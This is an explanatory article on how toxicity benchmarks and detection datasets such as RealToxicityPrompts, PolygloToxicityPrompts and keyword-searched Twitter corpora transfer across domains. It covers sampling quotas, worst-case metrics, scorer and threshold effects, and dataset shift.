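# How Well Toxicity Benchmarks Generalise Across Text Sources and Domains

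## What toxicity benchmarks measure and what it means for a result to transfer

Toxicity benchmarks are collections of text that researchers use to test software that detects abusive language, or to measure how often language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) produce it. Most of the text comes from places where strangers argue online, such as Twitter, newspaper comment sections, and web pages that Reddit users have linked to. People then use the resulting scores in very different settings. For example, a bank choosing a model for its help desk may look up the model's toxicity score, although few of its customers write to it as they would on Reddit. How useful the score is to the bank depends on what it is based on and how the bank's text differs from the benchmark's.

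### Toxicity, hate speech and offensive language

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, such as "Only an idiot would ask that."

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes toxicity as covering rude or unreasonable language in general, while hate speech targets people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. "People of that faith shouldn't be allowed to rent here" is hate speech on most readings, though it contains no rude word. Offensive language is a looser term for swearing and crudeness, whether or not it targets anyone. "The damn printer has jammed again" is mildly offensive, but hardly anyone would leave a conversation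 over it.

Datasets define toxicity differently. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications and found no common definition. Some datasets ask annotators (the people who label the texts) for a yes or no on hate speech, while others offer a choice between hateful, offensive but not hateful, and neither. A researcher who merges "hateful" and "offensive" into "toxic" may well count the printer sentence as toxic, while one who keeps only "hateful" leaves it out. A single organisation can also use two definitions. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion, while its labelling instructions let annotators mark a comment that meets either condition.

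### Detection datasets and prompt sets

A detection dataset is a set of texts labelled toxic or non-toxic. Researchers use it to train or test a classifier, and the test results describe the classifier. Sensitivity is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that it flags. Papers often report a summary measure instead, such as the F1 score or the AUC. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

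A prompt set is a list of texts to feed to a language model. The researcher gives the model each prompt, collects what it writes, and passes the output to a scorer, which may be a classifier, another language model or a panel of people. The resulting number describes the model that wrote the output. The simplest such number is a toxicity rate, the share of outputs that a given scorer marks as toxic at a given threshold.

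Some published figures that look like toxicity rates measure something else. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, the best-known prompt set, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had each model write 25 continuations of every prompt. They reported expected maximum toxicity, which is the average of the highest score among the 25, and toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, but the share of its continuations that were toxic may have been much smaller. If every continuation had the same independent chance q of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be 1 − (1 − q)^25, which reaches 0.48 when q is about 2.6 percent. Prompts differ in how much toxicity they draw out, so the true average is probably higher, but we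 can't work out by how much from the published figure alone.

The scorer in that study and many others was Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments. Its first testers included The New York Times and Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). Given a piece of text, it returns a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity and, on request, for related attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. By February 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day (Jigsaw, 2021). Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. The service closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no help in moving to a replacement. After that date, nobody will be able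 to repeat the scoring behind a decade of published toxicity rates.

### Why the rate does not belong to the model alone

A model's toxicity rate depends on the source of the prompts, the rule for sampling them, the task, the decoding settings, the scorer and the threshold. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same, so the rate is not a property of the model alone, though people tend to quote it as one.

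The source of the prompts can greatly affect measured toxicity. Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) ran the same models on several prompt sets in *ROBBIE*. With the same scorer and settings, GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, had a toxicity rate of 0.35 percent on prompts from Wikipedia articles and 17.7 percent on AdvPromptSet, a collection of sentences mostly from online discussions. The source does not explain all of this fiftyfold difference, because Esiobu and colleagues deliberately picked sentences for AdvPromptSet that contained words from lists of toxic and bias-related terms. The choice of prompts also matters within a single source. Gehman and colleagues took all their prompts from one collection of web text, and GPT-2's toxicity probability was 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts and 0.88 on the toxic ones. Any average over the two groups therefore depends on how many of each the benchmark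 includes.

*Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) changed the task by asking five models to summarise benchmark prompts instead of responding to them. The score for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, rose from 5.9 to 24.4 percent on toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. This is presumably because a faithful summary of a toxic sentence repeats some of its toxic content.

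Decoding settings control how a model picks each next word from the probabilities it assigns. A low "temperature" favours the most likely words, and other settings exclude unlikely words. When Esiobu and colleagues ran Meta's LLaMA 7B at temperature 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most likely words at each step, its toxicity rate on RealToxicityPrompts was 0.79 percent. At temperature 1.0 and with a looser cut-off, it was 1.74 percent. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, found that the effect of these settings depends on the prompts. Allowing less likely words made the output of GPT-2 Large more toxic with story-writing prompts, but less toxic with highly toxic prompts, because toxic words were then among the most likely continuations.

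A toxicity result also depends on the scorer and the threshold, which are applied after the model has finished writing. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676 even though the texts were the same. They also rescored the full sentences, of which about 25 percent scored 0.5 or more and about 5 percent scored 0.75 or more. Both are correct toxicity rates for the same texts and scorer at different thresholds, and Hartmann and colleagues note that studies often fail to report which threshold they used.

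### How a target can differ from its source

The source is the population of texts behind a benchmark, and the target is the population that someone wants to know about. Prevalence is the true share of toxic texts in a population. A scorer does not report prevalence directly. It reports the share of texts that it flags, which González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, write as follows:

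flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose a company takes a scorer trained on posts from a hobby forum and applies it to customers' messages to a support chatbot. (The figures here are invented.) On the forum, 10 percent of posts are toxic, and the scorer has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. It therefore flags 8 percent of all posts correctly and 4.5 percent wrongly, 12.5 percent in total.

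How well a result transfers to the chat depends on what has changed. P(text) is how often each possible text occurs, P(label) is the shares of toxic and non-toxic texts, and P(label given text) is the probability that a particular text counts as toxic. P(text given label) describes what toxic and non-toxic texts each look like.

In a prevalence shift, P(label) changes and P(text given label) stays the same. Customers are mostly civil, so only 0.5 percent of chat messages are toxic, but toxic and harmless messages each read like their counterparts on the forum. Sensitivity and the false positive rate carry over, since each describes how the classifier treats one class of text and neither class has changed. The flagged share does change, to 5.4 percent, which is more than ten times the true prevalence because nearly all the flags are now false alarms. With the same classifier, precision drops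 from 64 to 7 percent and the F1 score from 0.71 to 0.14.

P(label given text) usually changes as well. An ambiguous message is more likely to be an insult in a place where insults are common. This effect can be large. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.8 is accurate there, the odds that such a text is toxic are four to one. In a population where only one text in a hundred is toxic, the odds become 4 to 99 by Bayes' rule, or a probability of about 4 percent.

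In a text shift, P(text) changes and P(label given text) stays the same. Support messages are short, full of order numbers, and contain sentences like "your update killed my battery" or "please kill my subscription". A reader would call these sentences harmless on the forum too, but they were rare there, so the scorer has had little chance to learn that they are harmless. If its sensitivity falls to 60 percent and its false positive rate rises to 8 percent, it will flag 8.3 percent of the messages, even though the share that is toxic is still 0.5 percent. An example from González and colleagues is Twitter's doubling of the maximum tweet length in 2017. Tweets got longer, but the change did not affect which opinions counted as positive.

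In a definition shift, P(label given text) changes while P(text) stays the same. For example, "You're useless" is toxic when one forum member writes it to another, but the company may reasonably decide not to count it when a customer types it to a bot, because it insults nobody. González and colleagues include cases where only the cut-off on a rating scale moves, which changes the labels of texts near it. The company cannot detect a definition shift from unlabelled chat messages, however many it collects, so it has to label some of them under its own definition.

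The table sets out the definitions, following González and colleagues.

| Shift | P(text) | P(label) | P(text given label) | P(label given text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Text shift | changes | may change | changes | same |
| Definition shift | same | usually changes | changes | changes |

The machine learning literature mostly calls these prior probability shift (or label shift), covariate shift and concept shift.

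Prevalence shift and text shift can overlap. If a text's wording completely determined its label, a change in prevalence could leave P(label given text) unchanged and so fit both definitions. González and colleagues avoid this overlap by requiring that a text shift also change what toxic or harmless texts look like, and the table includes that requirement. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) also restricts prevalence shift to problems where the label produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Whether toxicity meets this restriction is arguable, because a hostile writer produces a hostile text, but the annotator reads the text before choosing the label. Pure prevalence shift is therefore best treated as an idealisation, and González and colleagues concede that its central condition is hard to meet or verify in practice. A real move from forum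 to chatbot would probably involve some of all three shifts.

### Levels and rankings

A benchmark's levels transfer if the rates in the target are about the same as in the source. Its rankings transfer if the systems keep the same order, even if their rates change.

Models can rank in the same order on two sets of prompts even when their toxicity rates on one set don't predict their rates on the other. Esiobu and colleagues found that OPT-175B, a large model from Meta, had a toxicity rate of 1.05 percent on the Wikipedia prompts and 31.7 percent on AdvPromptSet. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot model of the same size, had lower rates on both, at 0.57 and 29.0 percent. But the order can also reverse. With the same scorer and settings, LLaMA 7B had a lower rate than GPT2-XL on the Wikipedia prompts (0.23 against 0.35 percent) and a higher rate on AdvPromptSet (23.3 against 17.7 percent).

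There is a reason to expect rankings to be sturdier, at least where the scorer is the problem. If a scorer makes the same errors on two systems' outputs, the formula for the flagged share gives

gap in flagged shares = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × gap in prevalence

If the scorer has the same error rates on both systems' outputs, its errors shrink the measured gap between the systems but cannot reverse it as long as sensitivity exceeds the false positive rate. Unequal error rates can reverse it. For example, suppose 2 percent of model A's outputs and 1 percent of model B's are toxic, and the scorer catches 80 percent of the toxic outputs from each. If A produces formal prose, on which the false positive rate is 1 percent, and B produces slang, on which it is 4 percent, the scorer flags 2.6 percent of A's outputs and 4.8 percent of B's. Model A then appears safer even though it is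 more toxic.

Rankings are also fragile when systems have similar scores. Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version of Perspective to rescore the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public comparison of language models. The toxicity rate of OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd.

Which kind of transfer matters depends on the decision. A ranking is often enough for a team choosing between two models or checking whether a new filter helps. A company needs a level to decide whether a model is fit to launch, how many moderators to hire or what to promise a regulator. Some choices between models also require levels. Suppose a safer model costs more to run and produces half as many toxic replies. If the current rate is 2 percent, switching prevents 10,000 toxic replies in every million. If it is 0.02 percent, switching prevents 100, and the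 company might prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

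## Samples stratified by toxicity: RealToxicityPrompts

RealToxicityPrompts consists of 100,000 sentence beginnings from real web pages. Gehman and colleagues sorted sentences by toxicity score and took equal numbers from each part of the scale, so the prompts don't reflect how common toxic text is on the web. This makes the set a toxicity-stratified sample, meaning one with a fixed quota for each range of scores. A natural sample is a random draw in which toxic text is about as common as it is in the population. Researchers were still using this prompt set in 2026, and the quotas affect its published results in ways that are easy to miss.

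### From Reddit links to half sentences

The sentences come from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of about 8 million English documents. Its creators wanted an open copy of the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, so they gathered links posted on Reddit, kept those from posts with a karma (Reddit's popularity score) of at least 3, and downloaded the linked pages. The corpus therefore contains web pages rather than Reddit conversation, and most of its most frequent sources are news sites. Reddit users still chose the pages, and the Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts* page notes that these users are predominantly young men. At least 3 percent of the documents had been shared in forums that Reddit has since banned or restricted.

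Gehman and colleagues split the documents into sentences and dropped any with fewer than 64 or more than 1,024 characters. They scored the rest with Perspective and drew 25,000 sentences from each of four ranges: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. They then cut each sentence in half by word count, using the first half as the prompt and the second as the human-written continuation, and scored each half again. The prompts are short, averaging 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the minimum sentence length excludes sentences like "Where is my new card?", which are common in a help desk's chat window.

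Half of the 100,000 sentences score 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with 2.1 percent of documents in the OpenWebText Corpus as a whole. Comparing sentences with documents is rough, but it suggests that the quotas raised the share of toxic text more than twentyfold. The 2.1 percent is not unusually low. Gehman and colleagues found 4.3 percent in GPT-2's training data and cite an earlier estimate that between 0.1 and 3 percent of online content is abusive or toxic.

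Each prompt is natural in that a person wrote it, which has led some researchers to treat the whole set as natural too. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, lists "Representative of real-world text distribution" among the dataset's characteristics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim more generally, in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, that datasets drawn from Wikipedia, Reddit and the web are more representative of everyday language. That may be true of the wording of individual prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, but not of how often toxic ones occur.

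### What the quotas are good for

Gehman and colleagues explain in a footnote that they had to oversample toxic text because it is relatively rare online. If 2.1 percent of sentences were toxic, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 2,100 toxic ones, and finding 25,000 sentences for the top range alone would take well over a million. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, or 2.5 million in total, so the researchers had good reason not to spend most of that effort on harmless text.

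The quotas let them measure how a prompt's toxicity affects what a model writes next. The main measure was toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. Across the five models they tested, all from 2018 to 2020, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 on toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.60 on non-toxic ones. These scores are now dated, but the experiments still show how the benchmark behaves.

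The design also suits comparisons, since every system gets the same prompts. Gehman and colleagues tried several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic and tested each with toxic prompts, with non-toxic prompts, and with no prompt at all. The table gives the toxicity probabilities. (Another version of the paper has 0.88 and 0.48 for unmodified GPT-2 where this one has 0.87 and 0.47.)

| Version of GPT-2 | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
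|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Trained with "toxic" and "non-toxic" tags | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Blocked from using listed swearwords and slurs | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Steered towards non-toxic vocabulary | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Trained further on non-toxic text | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The order is the same in all three columns, apart from one tie. A team that only wanted to find the best method could have used any of the three, even though the levels differ greatly. The order was less stable for systems with close scores. GPT-2 had a slightly higher toxicity probability than GPT-3 on toxic prompts (0.87 against 0.86) but a lower one on non-toxic prompts (0.47 against 0.50).

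### Many "non-toxic" prompts come from toxic sentences

The quotas apply to whole sentences, but researchers report results by the score of the prompt, the first half of each sentence. This creates a selection effect that is less obvious than the oversampling.

By construction, 50,000 of the sentences score 0.5 or more, but only 21,888 of the prompts do. The other 78,112 prompts count as non-toxic. Even if every toxic prompt came from a toxic sentence, 50,000 − 21,888 = 28,112 toxic sentences would still have a non-toxic first half. So at least 36 percent of the "non-toxic" prompts begin sentences that Perspective scored as toxic. These prompts are in the set partly because of how their human writers finished the sentences.

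In a natural sample, a far smaller share of non-toxic prompts would come from toxic sentences. If 2.1 percent of sentences were toxic and 56 percent of those had a non-toxic first half (the minimum share in the benchmark), the figure would be about 1 percent.

The remaining non-toxic prompts are also unrepresentative of ordinary text. The great majority of ordinary sentences presumably have toxicity scores from 0 to 0.25, but that range had the same quota of 25,000 as the others, so at most 32 percent of the non-toxic prompts can come from it.

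Some of the paper's examples show the effect. Gehman and colleagues highlight four innocuous prompts that led several models to write highly toxic text. One is "So, I'm starting to think she's full", and another ends with "called me". Both stop just before a likely insult. One of GPT-2's continuations of the first prompt began with "of water", while another completed the vulgar idiom and scored above 0.9. A model that has learned English well will often complete the idiom, because people usually finish the sentence that way.

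The human continuations, which are the second halves of the sentences, have a higher average toxicity score than the prompts (0.38 against 0.29), and the two scores have a slight negative correlation (−0.08). Gehman and colleagues infer that toxicity is usually confined to one half of a sentence. But the quotas probably contribute to the negative correlation. If a sentence was picked for its high overall score and its first half is clean, its second half is very likely to be toxic. In a natural sample the correlation could well be positive, since a writer who is rude in the first half of a sentence may stay rude in the second.

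The size of the effect depends on which toxicity scores are used. With the later Perspective scores that Pozzobon and colleagues obtained, fewer sentences count as toxic, and the minimum share of non-toxic prompts that come from toxic sentences falls from 36 to about 15 percent. That is still many times the share in a natural sample.

Gehman and colleagues show that language models can produce toxic text "even in innocuous contexts", and an autocomplete system will sometimes receive a sentence that breaks off before an insult. But such sentences are much rarer in ordinary use than among these prompts, so a toxicity probability of 0.47 on the prompts is a poor guide to how often models produce toxic text in ordinary use.

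### The worst of 25 attempts

Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both depend only on the most toxic output for each prompt. The original protocol uses 25 outputs per prompt, each with at most 20 tokens.

GPT-2 has a toxicity probability of 0.47 on non-toxic prompts, which would mean that only about 2.5 percent of its outputs were toxic if every output carried the same risk. The metric is not a rate per output, though Gehman and colleagues write that a higher value means the model generates toxicity more frequently, and later papers describe it similarly.

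That 2.5 percent is a minimum, because some prompts are riskier than others. Suppose 40 percent of prompts had a 20 percent chance of producing a toxic output each time, and the rest had a 0.5 percent chance. The toxicity probability would still be 0.47, but 8.3 percent of all outputs would be toxic. The metric counts only the first toxic output from each prompt, so it misses more of them when they are concentrated in fewer prompts. In the most extreme case, 47 percent of prompts would always produce toxic text and the others never would, so 47 percent of outputs would be toxic. The published number is therefore compatible with a toxic share anywhere from 2.5 to 47 percent.

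HELM, the public comparison of language models, illustrates this because it reports a metric of each kind, using 5 outputs per prompt. In the results that Pozzobon and colleagues collected, OpenAI's original GPT-3 model had a toxicity probability of 0.117 on non-toxic prompts. If these prompts all carried the same risk, 2.5 percent of the outputs would be toxic, but HELM reports 3.4 percent. On toxic prompts, the same assumption gives 7.0 percent, but HELM reports 10.5 percent.

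The gap between 5 and 25 outputs matters even more. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, warns that both metrics rise as researchers draw more samples. If each output had a 2.5 percent chance of being toxic, toxicity probability would be 12 percent for 5 outputs, 22 percent for 10, 47 percent for 25 and 92 percent for 100. Expected maximum toxicity for GPT-2 writing without a prompt also rose, from 0.45 over 25 outputs to 0.65 over 100.

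One comparison in the original paper may have this problem. Besides the methods in the table above, Gehman and colleagues tested PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-2 as it generates text. PPLM took 14 seconds per output instead of 0.2, so they drew only 10 outputs per prompt, on a tenth of the prompts. Its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.17, the lowest of any method, followed by 0.22 for further training on non-toxic text. According to the results table, all figures cover 25 outputs. If PPLM's figure rests on 10, drawing 25 could raise it to as much as 0.37, and PPLM might rank second.

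Developers sometimes need a worst-case metric. If an autocomplete tool shows five suggestions at once, a single toxic one can embarrass its owner, so it makes sense to measure the chance that at least one of the five is toxic. But the test should then generate as many outputs per prompt as users see. A help desk chatbot sends one reply at a time, so its owner needs the share of replies that are toxic.

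### Reweighting the results to a natural mix

A benchmark that reports a separate rate for each stratum, or group of prompts, lets anyone recombine the rates for a different mix:

overall rate = sum over strata of (share of prompts in the stratum × rate in the stratum)

GPT-2's toxicity probability is 0.87 in the stratum of toxic prompts and 0.47 in the stratum of non-toxic prompts. In the benchmark, 21.9 percent of prompts are toxic, so GPT-2's overall toxicity probability is 0.219 × 0.87 + 0.781 × 0.47 = 0.56. If only 2.1 percent of prompts were toxic, it would be 0.021 × 0.87 + 0.979 × 0.47 = 0.48.

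The 2.1 percent is only an illustration. It is the share of toxic documents in the OpenWebText Corpus, and the share among half sentences may well be different. The exact value has little effect because, when toxic prompts are rare, the result depends almost entirely on the rate for non-toxic ones. The result is 0.47 with no toxic prompts and 0.49 with 5 percent.

The reweighted figure is also weakest here. The formula assumes that the benchmark's non-toxic prompts resemble those in the target, but at least 36 percent of the benchmark's come from toxic sentences, and reweighting the group as a whole does not correct that mix. As an invented example, suppose GPT-2's toxicity probability were 0.70 on non-toxic prompts from toxic sentences and 0.34 on the others. The average on the benchmark's non-toxic prompts would be the observed 0.47. In a natural sample, where about 1 percent of non-toxic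 prompts come from toxic sentences, it would be 0.34.

The real split is unknown, but GPT-2's toxicity probability without a prompt, 0.33, gives some reason to think the benchmark's figure is high. Part of the gap between 0.48 and 0.33 may come from a difference in task, because a prompted model has to finish someone else's sentence instead of starting a new text on a topic of its own. The assumption of equal risk is reasonable for unprompted outputs because they all start from the same point, and it implies that about 1.6 percent of them were toxic.

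A better way to reweight would be to base the weights on the score of the whole sentence, because Gehman and colleagues sampled by that score. An analyst would work out what share of all eligible sentences in the OpenWebText Corpus falls in each of the four ranges, calculate the model's rate separately for the prompts from each range, and combine the shares and rates with the formula. If the researchers drew sentences at random within each range, this would undo the selection on the continuation. It is feasible because they released scores for the text of the whole corpus, but the paper's results tables split the prompts only by the prompts' own scores.

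Even this corrected rate would apply only to the beginnings of sentences of a certain length on web pages that Reddit users liked, so a bank would still have to consider how its customers' messages differ from those. If the analyst started from toxicity probabilities, the corrected rate would still be the chance of at least one toxic output in 25. The same formula works for ordinary toxicity rates, provided someone has recorded the score of every output.

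### Variants with the same name

Many papers report results "on RealToxicityPrompts" after changing the prompts, the number of outputs or the scorer, so their numbers are often not comparable with the original ones or with each other.

HELM, the most prominent case, uses 1,000 of the prompts with 5 outputs for each, and its main metric is the share of outputs that are toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found that HELM also counts identical toxic outputs for a prompt only once but still divides by five, which lowers the rate for models that repeat themselves. They also found that its default settings can make some models produce nearly the same text five times, and that it uses the score for the first section Perspective singles out instead of the score for the whole output.

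These changes can greatly alter a model's measured toxicity. GPT-3 had a toxicity probability of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts in the original paper and 0.117 in HELM. Going from 5 to 25 outputs could by itself raise HELM's figure to as much as 0.46, so the number of outputs may explain most of the gap. Pozzobon and colleagues conclude that HELM's toxicity results are not comparable with research that follows the original protocol. These results are also not typical of HELM as a whole, since *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, reports toxicity rates near zero for most of its core tasks.

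Other papers change the mix of prompts. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) uses 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts. GPT-2's original results, averaged over such an even split, would give a toxicity probability of 0.67, compared with 0.56 on the benchmark's own mix and 0.48 with 2.1 percent toxic prompts.

*DecodingTrust* (2023), an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT models, uses a more extreme selection. Gehman and colleagues had found 1,225 prompts on which each of their five unmodified models produced at least one output that scored 0.9 or more. The dataset marks such prompts as "challenging", and *DecodingTrust* uses about 1,200 prompts marked this way as its toxic set. Gehman and colleagues noted that some of these prompts were innocuous but contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase.

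A rate on these prompts is a worst case by design, but the prompts were selected using older models such as GPT-2 and may not be the ones that most reliably provoke a current chat model. Researchers still use the subset. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) runs it on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and adds instructions that ask for toxic text, forbid it or just tell the model to continue. It defines toxicity probability as the chance that a continuation scores at least 0.5. Read literally, that is the rate per output, whereas the term used to mean the chance that at least one of 25 continuations reaches that score.

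The scorer also varies. *Whispering Experts* (2024) keeps the 25 outputs but replaces Perspective with another classifier, because Perspective can change without notice. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) also uses a different classifier, and draws 100 outputs per prompt. The table compares the set-ups.

| Source of the set-up | Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Scorer |
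|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | 100,000 | 25 | Perspective |
| *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* | 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic | 20 | Perspective |
| HELM, as described by Pozzobon and colleagues | 1,000 | 5 | Perspective, first section only |
| *DecodingTrust* | 1,200 "challenging" and 1,200 random non-toxic | 25 | Perspective |
| *Whispering Experts* | 5,000 at random | 25 | Another classifier |
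| *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* | The first 1,000 in the dataset | 100 | Another classifier |

Drawing 100 outputs per prompt is useful because models have become much less toxic since 2020. The paper notes that the vast majority of the prompts are unlikely to get a toxic response from current models, though some still do. The change was already visible in *DecodingTrust*, where the GPT models had a toxicity probability of around 1 percent on non-toxic prompts over 25 outputs. If every prompt carried the same risk, about 1 output in 2,500 would be toxic. The true rate could be several times higher if a small number of prompts produce most of the toxic outputs, and finding out takes many attempts per prompt.

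### PolygloToxicityPrompts

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is a successor in 17 languages, and its team included two of the original researchers. It kept the stratified design. For each language, the team took 6,250 documents from each of the four score ranges and cut them in half, which gave 425,000 prompts. Because they used whole documents instead of sentences, the prompts are much longer, at about 400 tokens on average.

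Toxic text was even harder to find than before. One of the two main sources, a multilingual web collection called mC4, had already removed pages that contained listed bad words. In nine of the languages, including French, Arabic and Korean, fewer than 0.01 percent of 5 million documents scored as toxic. To fill quotas of 50 percent, Jain and colleagues machine-translated toxic documents from other languages, which make up about a sixth of the prompts. For English, they also drew on a collection that other researchers had assembled with a bad-words list.

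Since the quotas again apply to the text before it is cut, some non-toxic prompts will be the clean first halves of toxic documents. The effect may be weaker than in RealToxicityPrompts, because the first half of a document has more room for toxic content than the first half of a sentence. The 36 percent figure should therefore not be carried over.

Jain and colleagues draw 10 outputs of up to 512 tokens per prompt and mainly report average toxicity, the mean score of all outputs. This removes the main defect of the older metrics, since a mean does not rise with the number of outputs. However, average toxicity is still not a toxicity rate. An average of 0.2 could mean that every output scores 0.2, so none is toxic at the usual threshold, or that a fifth of them score 1 and the rest score 0.

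They write that the different metrics show similar trends, but the choice of metric can change how models rank. In the languages with the most available text, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo had a higher average toxicity than the open model bloomz-7b1 (0.197 against 0.182), but it produced at least one toxic output for fewer of the prompts (26 against 34 percent). A likely reason is that GPT-3.5-Turbo's toxic outputs were concentrated in fewer prompts.

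Output length may also affect the ranking, because a longer text has more room for something toxic. Jain and colleagues suspect that the smallest bloomz model got low scores partly because its answers were short and poor. Its answers averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The equal quotas also limit comparisons between languages. The benchmark measures how a model responds when half of the source documents in each language are toxic, whatever the natural share. A higher score in Hindi than in Russian could reflect weaker safety training in Hindi, which is one of the explanations Jain and colleagues suggest. It does not show that Hindi speakers will see more toxic text, because that also depends on what they write to the model.

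The quotas probably also exaggerate some differences between models. Jain and colleagues found that output toxicity correlated more strongly with prompt toxicity in base models (0.65), which are trained only to continue text, than in models further trained to follow instructions (0.44) or to match people's preferences (0.49). Base models also had the highest average toxicity. Drawing half the sample from toxic documents therefore likely raises base models' scores the most, and their disadvantage would be smaller on a natural mix of prompts.

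## Datasets drawn from social media and how their posts were chosen

Toxic posts are rare on most platforms, so researchers who build a detection dataset need a way to find enough of them. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, cite estimates that between 0.001 and 8 percent of posts are abusive, depending on the platform. Most researchers therefore search for posts that are likely to be toxic instead of labelling a natural sample, nearly all of which would be harmless.

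Searching for toxic posts raises their share of the dataset, but each way of searching also favours certain topics, authors, wordings or target groups. The toxic posts in the dataset therefore differ from those on the platform, and often the harmless ones do too. A classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate would carry over to the platform if only the share of toxic posts differed (a pure prevalence shift), but these other differences can change both rates.

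### Why researchers search for toxic posts

The main reason for searching for toxic posts instead of sampling at random is the cost of labelling. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) had three crowdworkers label each of 9,667 tweets and paid about $5,000, or roughly 52 cents per tweet. At that price, finding 1,000 toxic posts in a random sample from a platform where 1 percent are toxic would require labelling 100,000 posts for about $52,000. If a search raises the toxic share to 14 percent, it would require labelling about 7,100 posts for about $3,700.

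A small random sample is affordable to label but gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity, the share of toxic posts that a classifier catches. Suppose 10,000 random posts include 100 toxic ones and a classifier catches 80 of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 72 to 88 percent. If the 10,000 posts had instead come from a search and included 1,400 toxic ones, the same catch rate would give an interval of about 78 to 82 percent, but only for the kinds of toxic posts that the search turned up. The random sample is better for measuring the false positive rate, because its 9,900 harmless posts are ordinary ones.

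Labelling can also harm annotators. Rahman and colleagues mention that annotators at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which prepares language datasets, had nightmares after labelling news articles. This is a good reason to label no more toxic posts than necessary, but it does not clearly favour targeted sampling. Annotators have to read 1,000 toxic posts to collect 1,000 under either method, and a targeted sample gives them fewer harmless posts in between.

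Targeted sampling is most useful for training, because a classifier trained on very few toxic examples tends to label everything harmless. It is also useful for comparing how well classifiers detect a particular kind of abuse. It gives poor estimates of prevalence, precision or the number of false alarms on a platform.

### Keyword search

The easiest way to choose posts is to search for words that often appear in toxic ones. For a dataset released in 2016, Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for 17 terms, found about 130,000 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them as racist, sexist or neither. About a third of the labelled tweets were racist or sexist. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer describe the dataset in *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019) as by far the most frequently used for detecting abusive language.

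Wiegand and colleagues found that the search had produced a strong topic bias. Many of the tweets discuss women in sport, especially whether they are fit to be football commentators, and many of these are sexist. When the researchers ranked words by their association with abusive tweets, "commentator" came first, "football" third and "announcer" fourth. In a Twitter dataset that was closer to a random sample, the top ten words were nearly all swearwords, slurs and insults.

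A classifier trained on the dataset flagged 70 percent of 500 new tweets mentioning football or sport as abusive, although at most 5 percent were. It therefore wrongly flagged at least 68 percent of the harmless tweets. Removing 25 topic words from the dataset before training and testing the classifier again lowered its F1 score from 0.80 to 0.75. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.76, so the search terms had been helping the classifier predict the labels.

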